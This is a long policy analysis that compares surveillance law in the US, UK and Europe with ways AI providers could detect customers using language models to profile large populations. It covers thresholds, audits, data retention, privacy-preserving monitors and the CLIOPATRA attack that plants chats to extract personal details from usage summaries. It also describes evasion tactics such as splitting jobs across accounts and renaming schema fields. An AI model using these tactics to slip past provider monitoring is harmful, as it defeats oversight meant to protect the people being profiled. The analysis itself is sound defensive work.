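In June 2026, Chatrie v. United States made the length of location tracking less important in deciding whether it is a search. Police investigating a credit union robbery in Virginia had no suspect, so they used a "geofence" warrant to find out from Google which phones had been nearby. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) contrasts the few hours of data in this case with the days or months in Carpenter. The court ruled six to three, with Alito dissenting, that obtaining Okello Chatrie's location history was a search "even though for only a limited time" (quoted in Faegre Drinker's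 *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States*, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports Justice Elena Kagan's reasoning that people don't give up their privacy by doing ordinary things with a phone.

According to Just Security, the majority was concerned that even a short location record could reveal a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a political rally. A court therefore doesn't need to combine many pieces of information into a mosaic if one piece is sensitive enough. This supports measuring what a customer wants to know about people as well as how many people the workload covers. A form that records the religion of 500 people can deserve more attention than one that records the shoe size of five million.

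The mosaic cases only partly fit the register, because they are about learning many things about one person. A register may contain only two or three facts about each person, so a mosaic test applied to one row at a time could find no problem in any of the 25 million rows. The geofence case is a closer fit, because the police began with everyone in the area and narrowed the group down. Google first gave them data on 19 phones without names, then more data on nine, and finally the identities behind three. But the Supreme Court majority left lower courts to decide whether that warrant was specific enough and backed by enough suspicion, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

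### Where to draw the line

The law professor Orin Kerr raised the best-known objections to the mosaic theory soon after Jones, in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012). He argued that judges who adopt the theory have to answer a series of questions with little guidance from it. A provider that judges whole workloads has to answer very similar questions.

One open question in the mosaic theory is how long surveillance must last before it counts as a search. In Carpenter, the Supreme Court held that obtaining seven days of phone location records was a search, but nothing in the theory explains why six days would be different. An AI provider likewise has to decide whether to count the people in a workload over a day, a month or the life of the account.

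Judging surveillance in aggregate also requires deciding which kinds of information to combine. A court might consider GPS tracking, camera footage and bank records together, or each alone. Similarly, if an account merges records in March and infers people's politics in May, a provider has to decide whether to judge the two tasks together or separately.

Aggregation also requires deciding whose actions to count together. If two police forces each follow a car for four days without telling each other, it is unclear whether a court should count eight days or four. Similarly, suppose a provider sets a limit of 10,000 people profiled, and a consultancy analyses survey answers for twelve clients, with 1,000 people in each survey. The consultancy's total of 12,000 exceeds the limit, but each client's count is far below it. If the twelve clients are branches of one ministry, the provider should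 use the total.

Lower courts haven't settled these questions. *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter* (Tokson, 2020) discusses Kerr's observation that some lower courts had accepted the theory since 2018 and others had rejected it.

One reply is to measure where the mosaic forms, meaning the point at which combined observations reveal something new. *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* (2014) describes how computer scientists and lawyers used machine learning to look for that point. A provider could run the same kind of test with its own models. For example, Lee and colleagues guessed party allegiance much more accurately by combining GPT-4o's most confident answers about each person. Repeating this with 5, 50 and 500 posts per person would show how much text a useful profile requires. The experiment would make Kerr's question more precise but wouldn't answer it, because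 someone would still have to decide how accurate is too accurate.

A commentator at the Cato Institute granted that Kerr's objections were forceful but thought courts would need some version of the theory anyway. Following a car for a month used to take a team of officers, and the expense protected most people from being followed. A cheap tracking device removes that protection unless the law replaces it. The argument applies strongly to language models, which by the earlier estimate could fill in forms about a million people for roughly $700.

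Kerr's objections also matter less for a provider than for a court. If a judge sets the limit at seven days, a case may fail because the police watched for eight. A provider can use an arbitrary limit only to decide which customers to ask for more information, so a badly placed limit takes a few minutes of an innocent customer's time. The objections become serious again if exceeding the limit leads to an automatic ban.

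### Phone records and hops

The National Security Agency (NSA) used Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a US law passed after the attacks of September 2001, as the legal basis for collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The records included the numbers at each end of a call and its start and end times, but not what anyone said. Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed the programme in 2013.

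Since the agency already held everyone's records, the main limits applied to searching them. An analyst had to start from a phone number that officials reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism. The analyst could then look at the numbers in contact with it (one hop) and at those numbers' contacts (a second hop). The rules allowed three hops until early 2014 and two after that.

Suppose everyone has 100 contacts and no two people share any. One hop from a suspect reaches 100 people, two hops reach 10,000 and three reach a million. Real contacts overlap, so the true numbers would be lower. Even so, removing the third hop did far more to protect people than a modest cut in the number of suspects would have.

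A similar measure would help with AI agents. A customer might give an agent one name and ask it to profile everyone that person talks to online, then everyone those people talk to. Within a few hours, the agent would be profiling thousands of people. A monitor that compared the number of people the customer named with the number the agent went on to describe would detect this growth. It would not detect a customer who supplied a million names at the start.

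Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 and left the records with the phone companies, which searched them in response to specific orders. The NSA closed the remaining programme in 2019.

### How the FBI's queries went wrong

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from US companies without a separate court order for each target. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, puts the number of targets at 349,823 in 2025, up from 291,824 the year before. Somebody chose each target, so this was targeted surveillance, though on a large scale. It also collected messages from Americans in contact with the targets, and FBI agents could search the results for an American's name, email address or phone number.

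Such a search had to meet a three-part standard. The agent had to be looking for foreign intelligence, specific facts had to make it likely that the search would find some, and the search terms had to avoid bringing up unnecessary material. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) gives the most detailed account of what happened in practice.

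From about 2016, Justice Department lawyers reviewing the searches found a growing number that broke the rules. Many came from a tool that ran a long list of names as one batch with one justification, so an agent who misunderstood the standard could make thousands of improper queries in a single action. In one batch, the FBI searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst said the campaign was a target of foreign influence. But reviewers found sufficient ties to foreign influence for only eight of the search terms, according to a 2022 opinion by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervised the programme.

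A customer could likewise give a provider a good reason for a job but include people whom that reason doesn't cover. A company that has received threats on social media has grounds to investigate the people who sent them, but not to profile all 200,000 people who follow the same accounts. A provider should therefore ask why the customer needs information about these particular people, as well as what the project is for.

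The FBI changed its rules several times, partly because the early changes didn't work well enough:

| Problem | Change | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Agents didn't have to write down a reason | A menu of common reasons, with a box for other explanations | 2019 |
| Menu choices often failed to explain why an agent had searched for this person | A written account of the facts, at first before seeing the results and later before running the search | 2021, then 2023 |
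| One mistaken batch led to thousands of improper queries | A lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more queries, later for every batch | 2021, then 2023 |
| Searches included Section 702 data unless the agent excluded it | Searches leave the data out unless the agent asks for it | 2021 |
| Agents searched for politicians and other sensitive subjects | The deputy director's approval for politicians and journalists, and a lawyer's for religious leaders | 2022 |

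In April 2024, Congress wrote most of these changes into law. It also required a supervisor or lawyer to approve almost every search for an American, and the Justice Department to audit every such search within 180 days.

Prior approval of batches seems to have worked. Justice Department reviewers found no large batches that broke the query standard in 2023. PCLOB, a federal board that reviews how counterterrorism programmes affect privacy, also credits prior approval with reducing violations. The other changes are harder to judge because the FBI made so many in a few years that the Inspector General didn't try to measure each one's effect.

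In the year after the new law, the department reviewed 9,089 searches for Americans and found that 127 (1.4%) broke the rules. Of these, 68 failed the query standard itself. Agents had mistyped a search term in 37 of the 68, forgotten to narrow the search in 13, and lacked enough facts to justify the search in only 18.

### What counts as a query

The number of FBI searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The government's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* presents the change from 2022 to 2025 as a 94% drop.

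The figures leave out some searches. An FBI tool let agents pick a foreign target, choose from a list of people who had been in contact with that target, and read those people's messages. As Just Security explains, agents could find Americans' communications this way, but the FBI didn't treat these searches as queries, so it didn't count them. The Justice Department learned about the tool in August 2024, and the FBI disabled it in early 2025.

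The Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance, summarises press reports that the FBI then used another tool of the same kind and that the NSA and CIA had similar ones. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* reports that the surveillance court ruled that such searches count as queries when they look for information about Americans. The administration planned to appeal.

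Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, told CyberScoop that most of the uncounted searches would probably have complied with the rules, because they looked within results that agents had already obtained properly. He acknowledged that there are no data to check this. The 1.4% violation rate covers only the searches the FBI recorded and labelled as being about Americans.

A provider could make the same mistake by asking customers to declare a purpose for batch jobs but not for AI agents, which can profile the same people one web search at a time. But the provider has an advantage over the Justice Department's auditors, who depended heavily on the FBI's logs and labels. Every call passes through the provider's computers, so it can count the people in the calls itself without relying on the customer to label them correctly.

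Part of the fall in searches may also have come from the rules deterring agents from searches they should have run. Several FBI and Justice Department officials told the Inspector General that this might be happening, and that the FBI could miss a threat as a result. A provider that asks for written reasons should expect some legitimate customers to give up or go elsewhere, and small research groups would probably give up sooner than large companies.

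American judges also disagree about whether searching data that the government already holds is a separate search under the Constitution. Brookings cites a federal appeals court's 2019 opinion and a New York judge's December 2024 ruling to support requiring a warrant, or an exception to the warrant requirement, for searches about Americans. The surveillance court has rejected this argument. The dispute matters for AI because a customer may hold data lawfully and do harm later by having a model analyse it. Anthropic's policy takes the stricter view, since it covers analysis of data a customer has already collected.

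Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that collection can continue under court orders issued before then, for up to a year from the date of each order. The court reportedly gave its last authorisation in March 2026, and *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) says collection can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

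The leading Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, want to renew the law before the new Congress meets. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to do so through the annual defence bill. Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates oppose renewal without major reforms, and have long sought a warrant requirement for searches about Americans.

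### Britain's bulk powers

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 openly permits bulk collection. Under a bulk warrant, the intelligence agencies can intercept communications to and from people overseas, collect communications data or hack equipment without naming each person affected. A minister issues the warrant, and a senior judge must normally approve it before it takes effect. Analysts may select material for examination only for the purposes listed in the warrant.

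The Act also regulates bulk personal datasets, such as travel records or a telephone directory, that an agency keeps for analysis. A dataset qualifies if most of the people in it are not of interest to the agency and are unlikely to become so. The definition doesn't depend on size, so a list of 500 people can qualify while a list of 50,000 spyware targets chosen one by one might not.

A provider's reviewer could borrow the test by asking what share of the people in a workload the customer has a specific reason to examine. In the FBI's batch of donors, that share was eight in 19,000, or about 0.04%. A low share wouldn't prove wrongdoing by itself, since a bank screening its clients has no specific suspicion about most of them either. But the test would distinguish a company investigating 40 people who sent it threats from one profiling a whole city.

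In 2024, the UK Parliament created lighter rules for datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. Public posts might qualify, but a model can use them to infer someone's politics or identify who runs a pseudonymous account. Classifying data by how private they look before analysis doesn't account for the private information that analysis can reveal.

In Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom (2021), the European Court of Human Rights considered Britain's earlier bulk interception system, under a law from 2000, and didn't forbid bulk interception. The court divided the process into stages: collecting communications, searching them with selectors such as email addresses, having analysts read the results, and keeping or sharing them. The intrusion into privacy grows at each stage, so the court required "end-to-end safeguards". Authorities must assess at every stage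 whether the measure is necessary and proportionate, an independent body must authorise the operation at the outset, and independent bodies must supervise it and review it afterwards.

Britain's old system failed in three respects. A minister approved the warrants with no independent check, the applications didn't describe the kinds of selectors analysts would use, and analysts needed no prior internal approval for selectors tied to an identifiable person.

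This staged approach suits model traffic better than a single threshold. A surveillance job can sort everybody with little effort per person and then investigate the few who stand out, much as the operator who tracked Uyghurs in Syria did. A provider could check the first stage lightly, by counting people and fields, and have a person review the account when the calls start to single out individuals. To do this, the provider has to recognise the two stages as one workload, even if the operator runs them from different accounts.

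### Data that the government buys

The warrant rule in Carpenter applies when the government compels a company to hand over records, but US agencies argue that it doesn't apply when they buy similar data on the open market. According to Just Security, US Special Operations Command paid for access to location data from apps including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military have also reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day.

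In 2024, the US intelligence agencies adopted a policy framework for such "commercially available information". It calls for extra protection if a dataset is sensitive, and each agency decides this by asking whether the data include:

- a "substantial" volume of Americans' personally identifiable information; or
- more than a minimal volume of data on Americans' activities that establish a "pattern of life" over an extended period.

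The framework doesn't define a substantial volume or give criteria for recognising a pattern of life. One agency could treat 10,000 people's locations as substantial while another sets the threshold at ten million, and both would comply. The framework also suggests sensible controls, such as restricting access, requiring written reasons and deleting Americans' details, but each agency decides which ones it needs.

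Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies share this weakness, since they set no numbers either. A flexible term lets a provider catch an operator who stays just below a fixed number, but it also lets the provider decide that a valuable customer's work isn't mass surveillance. If a review had to start at a fixed number, as suggested earlier, the provider's staff could argue about its outcome but not about whether to hold it.

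The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped federal agencies from buying certain data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. It passed the House in 2024, but the Senate didn't take it up. Similar bills, including the Government Surveillance Reform Act, are pending. Until one passes, agencies will probably keep buying such data without a warrant. This also matters for government contracts that rely on existing law.

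### What a provider could copy

The FBI's experience suggests that providers should ask for a purpose before a large job runs. For example, when a workload is about to cover more than 10,000 people, the provider could ask the customer who the people are, why it needs their data, where the data came from and who will receive the results. The customer should answer in its own words, because the surveillance court doubted that a choice from a menu explained why a particular search was justified.

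An operator can lie about its purpose, and can use a language model to write the lie, but it then has to keep its traffic consistent with that lie. If a customer says it is merging two lists of its own shoppers but its prompts contain Telegram posts about a protest, the provider has a contradiction to investigate that it wouldn't have if the customer had said nothing. An operator with a good cover story would still pass, so a stated purpose is more useful for catching careless operators than for clearing anyone.

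The threshold could be lower for certain subjects. The FBI requires senior approval for searches about politicians, candidates and journalists, and a lawyer's approval for searches about religious leaders, regardless of how many people are involved. A similar rule could have drawn attention to the Chinese religious affairs desk, which compiled files on cardinals and Presbyterian leaders. But it would also flag companies that track press coverage for their clients, because they routinely handle journalists' names.

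Audits should include unflagged work. The Justice Department reviewed a random sample of 498 FBI searches that agents had labelled as not being about Americans, and found that four broke the rules, including two that were about Americans. That is 0.8%, though with a sample of this size the true rate is probably between 0.2% and 2%.

Audits of this size can detect common mistakes but not rare ones. Surveillance operators are probably so rare that a random sample of 500 customers would seldom contain one. The provider would do better to sample 500 of the 20,000 customers in the earlier example who profile more than 10,000 people each. With 40 operators in that group, the sample would contain one on average, and the provider could also check the other 499 customers' stated purposes against their traffic.

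Somebody outside the team that runs the monitoring should check the results. The FBI set up its own audit office in 2020, but it never had enough staff, and in 2025 the FBI moved to fold it into another division and abolish its director's post. The Inspector General credits oversight, much of it by lawyers elsewhere in the Justice Department and by the court, with bringing the FBI's violations to light. An AI company could give an outside auditor access to its thresholds, a sample of its decisions and the results of simulated surveillance jobs.

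A provider could also publish yearly figures, as the intelligence agencies do, on how many workloads passed the threshold, how many it reviewed and how many it stopped. The dispute over the FBI's filter tools suggests that the provider should define "workload" alongside those figures.

### What a provider doesn't have

Oversight bodies supervise people whose identity and job they already know. An FBI agent has to take annual training, give reasons and accept an audit. An agent who breaks the rules can lose access, be reassigned or face an internal investigation. An AI provider can require answers as a condition of service, but it can't compel a customer to produce documents or testify. A customer who dislikes the questions can move to another provider or run an open model.

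Auditors can also check a reason against the facts. If an agent writes that a person is in contact with a foreign spy, the auditor can ask the FBI for the evidence. An AI provider has only the list itself to check a customer's claim that everyone on it gave consent, because any consent forms are on the customer's computers.

In 2018, the surveillance court found that the FBI's procedures, as agents applied them, violated both the law and the Constitution, and the FBI had to change them. An AI company can't provide that kind of independent check on itself, because it writes its own rules, decides who has broken them and hears the appeals. Its decisions also don't form public case law, so a newsroom can't look up how the company treated other journalists who analysed leaks.

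The people in a register also have nowhere to complain. In Britain, someone who only suspects that the intelligence agencies are surveilling them can go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which can examine secret evidence. A provider could similarly let people ask whether any customer is profiling them. To answer, it would need to have kept its customers' prompts and search them for the person's name.

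## What does the monitoring itself cost in privacy?

A provider has to keep and link what its customers send to notice that one of them is profiling a population, or to tell a worried person whether they are in somebody's register. The million-person job priced earlier takes 30 days, and OpenAI and Anthropic usually keep API prompts for up to 30 days. By the end of the job, the provider would hold nearly all of the 50 million posts, along with the location and politics the model inferred for each person. The provider would then have a second copy of the register, covering people who may never have used its service.

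The provider would also store the prompts of customers who have nothing to do with surveillance. If 50 of a million customers run surveillance, as in the earlier example, that is 19,999 innocent customers for every surveillance operator.

### What providers keep today

Under its standard business terms, Anthropic deletes API prompts and answers within 30 days (*How long do you store my organization's data?*). If a classifier flags a conversation as a violation, Anthropic can keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Anthropic could therefore keep a wrongly flagged customer's score for five years after deleting the text that would disprove it.

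Zero data retention removes most of these records, but customers have to apply for it. Microsoft offers a similar option to customers whose data is too sensitive for the company to store and review.

A stateful monitor can't compare today's prompts with last week's if last week's no longer exist. The provider can still run a classifier on each call, and exceptions to zero retention let it keep some of what the classifier finds. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years, even from zero-retention customers. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse. Neither exception helps much in detecting a register, because no single call used to build it is likely to be flagged.

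Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI extends zero retention to batches, though, so a large profiling job doesn't fit easily under it. Anthropic stores batch data for 29 days, and OpenAI stores it until the customer deletes it. An operator who wanted zero retention would have to send the calls individually, at twice the batch price. Keeping the text out of the logs would then raise the cost of the million-person job from about $700 to about $1,400, which is a small increase.

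In June 2026, Anthropic required 30-day retention for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even for customers who otherwise had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks show up only across many requests, such as when an attacker tries the same forbidden request in hundreds of wordings. By default, no employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and the system records each access in a log they can't alter.

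The compulsory retention rule now covers six models, up to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. It doesn't cover Haiku 5.5, the cheap model that would suit a profiling job, so it would miss an operator who uses Haiku with zero retention.

The rule was unpopular. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks, wouldn't run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its private questions.

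Anthropic and OpenAI have since announced ways to compare calls over time without holding readable text themselves. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that stores the text in the customer's own cloud account, where Anthropic's software scans it and sends any flags to the customer. OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, also scans text in storage the customer controls, but it sends OpenAI the category and severity of each alert.

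| Arrangement | Where the text is | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, standard API | With Anthropic for up to 30 days, or two years if flagged | Not stated on the retention page |
| Anthropic, most capable models | Kept for 30 days, with Anthropic or the cloud company that supplies the model | Approved reviewers, through a logged process |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud account, if the customer chooses | The customer's staff |
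| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | Encrypted on OpenAI's servers | No human reviewers, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | With OpenAI, if a classifier flags it | OpenAI's reviewers |

Anthropic's new system sends its warnings to the customer, which suits a bank worried about stolen keys or a rogue employee. It is much less suited to detecting surveillance, because the customer may be the one conducting it and would then receive the warning about itself. Anthropic lists cyber and biological weapons work and stolen credentials as examples of what the system looks for, but does not mention surveillance.

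OpenAI would learn that something was wrong, but its staff would have to decide what to do without seeing the calls. A pollster under suspicion could show it had done nothing wrong only by choosing to hand over its data. An operator that controlled the storage might also delete or alter the text before the monitor read it. A provider could check for this by keeping a 32-byte hash of each call, which would no longer match if the text changed. The hashes for two million calls would take up 64 megabytes.

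### Monitoring with less text

Some designs keep less than the full text, and each gives up some ability to recognise surveillance.

The least intrusive design keeps only metadata, such as the account, the time of each call, the number of tokens and the payment details. Providers can still keep most of this under zero retention. Metadata helps to link accounts but doesn't show what the calls contain, so the profiling job would look like the online retailer whose chatbot makes 70,000 calls a day.

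A customer who wants answers in a fixed format can also send a schema, a machine-readable description of the form the model should fill in. Even under zero retention, Anthropic caches the schema for up to 24 hours after its last use, so a job that runs every day for a month would keep its schema cached all month. OpenAI treats schemas as system data rather than customer content. A schema for a register might list fields such as "religion" and "political_leaning" without including anyone's name.

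If a provider counted the calls that used each schema, it could learn that a customer had asked about religion two million times, and would store nothing about the people concerned. Providers keep schemas to make the feature work, so they should tell customers before using them for monitoring. An operator could evade the check by naming the field "a7" and explaining its meaning in the prompt.

Scores and labels carry more information. For each call, the monitor proposed earlier would write a short record of whom the call describes and what the customer wants to know. Together, these records could reveal that a law firm had asked about the health of 300 people on the same day, which might be enough to identify the lawsuit. Nobody can check whether a label was right once the text has been deleted.

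### Clio and its successors

Anthropic introduced Clio in 2024 to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. *CLIOPATRA* describes the main steps. A small model writes a short description of each chat, leaving out identifying details. A clustering program then groups similar descriptions. Clio drops groups with too few chats or users, and a larger model gives each remaining group a title and a two-sentence summary. Another model grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, and scores of 3 or higher pass.

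Anthropic has applied Clio to more than four million conversations to study what work people do with Claude. It now calls the system Anthropic Insights, and in August 2026 it announced a pilot to let outside researchers run their own studies. Clio's 2024 paper described automated accounts that coordinated their activity, so a summary of many chats can expose patterns that no single chat contains.

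If a group must contain chats from many users, the step that drops small groups will remove a profiling job run from one account before anyone sees it, even if the job includes two million calls. To catch such a job, a provider would have to count chats instead of users, which weakens the privacy protection for a single customer with unusual work.

Clio's protections can also fail. *CLIOPATRA* tested a local copy of the system by inserting chats designed to make the summaries reveal a particular person's details. The attack recovered the medical history in up to 65% of the targeted chats, all of them synthetic, and when it produced an answer, the answer was nearly always right. Anthropic says outside testers found no way to identify users in its pilot, but *CLIOPATRA* argues that the audit didn't consider an attacker who inserts chats. A surveillance operator already sends many chats, so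 anyone who builds a monitor on Clio should expect some of them to be hostile.

*Urania* (2025) does similar work with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. In its simplest form, the guarantee compares two collections of conversations, D and D′, that differ by one conversation. For any set of possible results S, the system M must satisfy:

P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S)

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 1, adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 2.7. A program that publishes the size of a group can meet this standard by adding random noise with an average size of about one conversation. The published count for a group of two million conversations would typically be off by only a few, but nobody could confidently tell whether a particular conversation was included.

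Noise therefore interferes little with finding large jobs. The difficulty is deciding whom to protect. A privacy guarantee that hid any one customer's presence would also hide a surveillance operator with one account. A monitor has to identify the customer while hiding the people described in the customer's prompts, so the guarantee should cover each of those people.

A provider could use a system like *Urania*, in its current form, to estimate how much profiling goes on, but not to identify who does it. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) applied it to conversations with Google's image model, Nano Banana. The system grouped the conversations and answered multiple-choice questions about each one, and the researchers released only totals with noise added. A provider could use the same method to count calls that infer a real person's politics.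 The total would include calls from pollsters and political scientists, but it would replace some of the guesswork about base rates.

### Secure hardware

A monitor could examine full prompts and show people only an alert. Confidential computing would keep the machine's owner from seeing the prompts, because the processor encrypts the program's memory. Remote attestation would let a customer check that the monitor is the one the provider promised, because the chip signs a fingerprint of the program it is running.

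*Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the head of OpenAI's private infrastructure team, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Every improvement to the detector changes the fingerprint of its code, so customers would have to decide again whether to trust it. The fingerprint is also much more useful if outsiders can inspect the code, but letting them do so would show surveillance operators what to avoid.

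*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that a promise about employees protects less than it seems to, because the company's software still has to unlock and read the text. When the comparison was published in September, neither company had published an independent audit of its new system. OpenAI's documentation now refers to a technical white paper.

### A counter that stores no names

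A provider could keep a running estimate of how many different people each account has asked about. While a call is still in memory, a small model picks out the names and handles of real people. A program combines each name with a secret key, hashes the result, updates a HyperLogLog counter and discards the name.

The version described earlier used 16,384 small counters to estimate the count to within about 1%. If the provider only wants to know whether an account's count has passed roughly 10,000 people, 256 counters are enough. They give a typical error of 1.04/√256, or 6.5%, and take up 192 bytes. Storing them for a million customers would take 192 megabytes.

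The million-person job covers about 33,000 people a day, so it would pass 10,000 people after roughly seven hours. A reviewer would then see an account, an estimate and a date, which is enough to justify asking the customer what the work is for but not closing the account.

Even if the counter stores no names, someone with both it and the key could test for a name by adding it and seeing whether the counter changes. A change would show that the name had not been added before; otherwise, it may have been. If the counter is made up of m small counters and has counted a large number of people, n, the probability that a new name changes it is about 0.72m/n. With 256 small counters and a million people, that is about 0.02%, so nearly every name would leave the counter unchanged and the test would reveal almost nothing.

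Small accounts get much less protection. Suppose a therapist's account has mentioned 50 people. With 16,384 counters, only about 0.2% of names the account has never mentioned would leave the total unchanged when added, so a name that leaves it unchanged very probably belongs to a patient. With 256 counters, the figure is about 12%, so it is less certain that the name is a patient's. Using fewer counters therefore improves privacy and also saves storage.

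The provider could also destroy the key each month, after which nobody could test names against old counters. But the same name would then produce a different hash each month, so the provider could no longer tell whether a customer was tracking the same people from month to month, which is one of the more useful signs of surveillance.

To see whom a limit of 10,000 would flag, suppose six accounts have these invented monthly totals:

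| Account | People named | People with a question about politics, religion, health or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Register of residents' politics | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Airline help desk | 400,000 | 2,000 |
| Email assistant | 300,000 | 1,000 |
| Family-history website | 250,000 | 60,000 |
| Group of clinics | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Polling company | 50,000 | 50,000 |

A simple count of names flags all six. An email assistant passes the limit without profiling anyone, because every message names a sender and several recipients. Counting only people about whom the customer asks something sensitive stops flagging the airline and the email assistant, but still flags the family historians, the clinics and the pollster. It also makes the record more revealing, because the provider now stores that this customer asked about the religion of 60,000 people.

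The counter would miss a register that an operator split over 101 unlinked accounts, each just under the limit. If the provider could link the accounts, it could merge their counters without seeing any names, as long as it had used the same key for every account. The counter would also have trouble if the operator used serial numbers in place of names.

### When a court wants the logs

In a copyright case against OpenAI, news publishers asked for ChatGPT's logs as evidence. The magistrate judge refused in January 2025 to make the company save everything. But on 13 May she ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

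The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to save logs as of 26 September, after four and a half months. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts connected with websites the publishers had listed.

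The publishers then got to see some of the logs. In January 2026, a district judge upheld orders requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations. OpenAI had offered to search for the relevant conversations instead, but the judge rejected its privacy objection, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs, so the sample was at most about 0.1% of the total. In March, the magistrate ordered another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

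Few of those users had anything to do with the dispute. Their conversations became evidence because OpenAI had them, and a court could just as easily obtain a provider's records of who profiles whom. OpenAI said the preservation order didn't affect zero-retention customers because it had never kept their data. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said whether a court could obtain logs that their new systems store in a customer's cloud account.

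Lawyers have also accused OpenAI of deleting too much. In July 2026, the publishers asked for sanctions over deleted conversation logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. In September, Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports, two users filed a proposed class action alleging that outside contractors review millions of private chats. A company accused both of deleting logs and of letting outsiders read them may find it safest to store as little as possible in the first place.

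### Passports and a hidden marker

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identity documents in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a user may have to show a passport, driving licence or identity card and take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Another company, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can look at them when needed, for example during an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't use the data for training and shares it further only where valid legal process requires it.

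Verifying a user's identity makes every other record about them more sensitive. Once an account is verified, metadata showing 500 calls on a Sunday night also shows who sent them. A newsroom in a country that jails reporters may avoid the service for this reason alone.

Some monitoring has been secret. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* traces a hidden check to version 2.1.91 of Claude Code, released on 2 April 2026. The program checked whether a user's traffic went through a proxy and whether the computer's clock used one of two Chinese time zones. It then altered the line giving today's date, which it sends with its requests, using characters that look normal to a reader but that Anthropic's servers could decode.

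Users exposed the tracking code in Claude Code at the end of June, and Anthropic said it would remove it. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer called the code an experiment meant to stop unauthorised resellers and distillation. By 7 July, Anthropic hadn't published a detailed account, and Alibaba had banned the tool. eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic’s Anti-Surveillance Stance Rings Hollow with Secret Claude Tracker Discovery* (2026) reports that the researcher who found the code called it a "serious breach of user trust".

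The marker contained much less information than the prompts sent with it, which Anthropic received anyway. People objected mainly because nobody had told them about it. But a published check would have been easy to evade, since a reseller can change a computer's time zone in seconds. The check could also have singled out the wrong people, such as a Uyghur user trying to avoid the Chinese authorities, because one of the two time zones, Asia/Urumqi, is named after the capital of Xinjiang.

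### What European law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects the people described in a prompt as well as the person who sent it. It treats a hashed name as personal data for anyone who can link it to a person, so hashing doesn't exempt a provider that holds the key. A counter that covers a million people is probably not personal data, because testing a name against it reveals almost nothing.

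The GDPR distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which acts on a controller's instructions. Anthropic describes itself as the processor for its API. But a provider that searches prompts for signs of surveillance does so for its own purpose, which would arguably make it a controller for that search. It would then need its own legal basis, most likely a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the interests of the people whose data it searches. The regulation's preamble mentions fraud prevention and network security as possible examples, and stopping customers from spying on strangers could reasonably be another.

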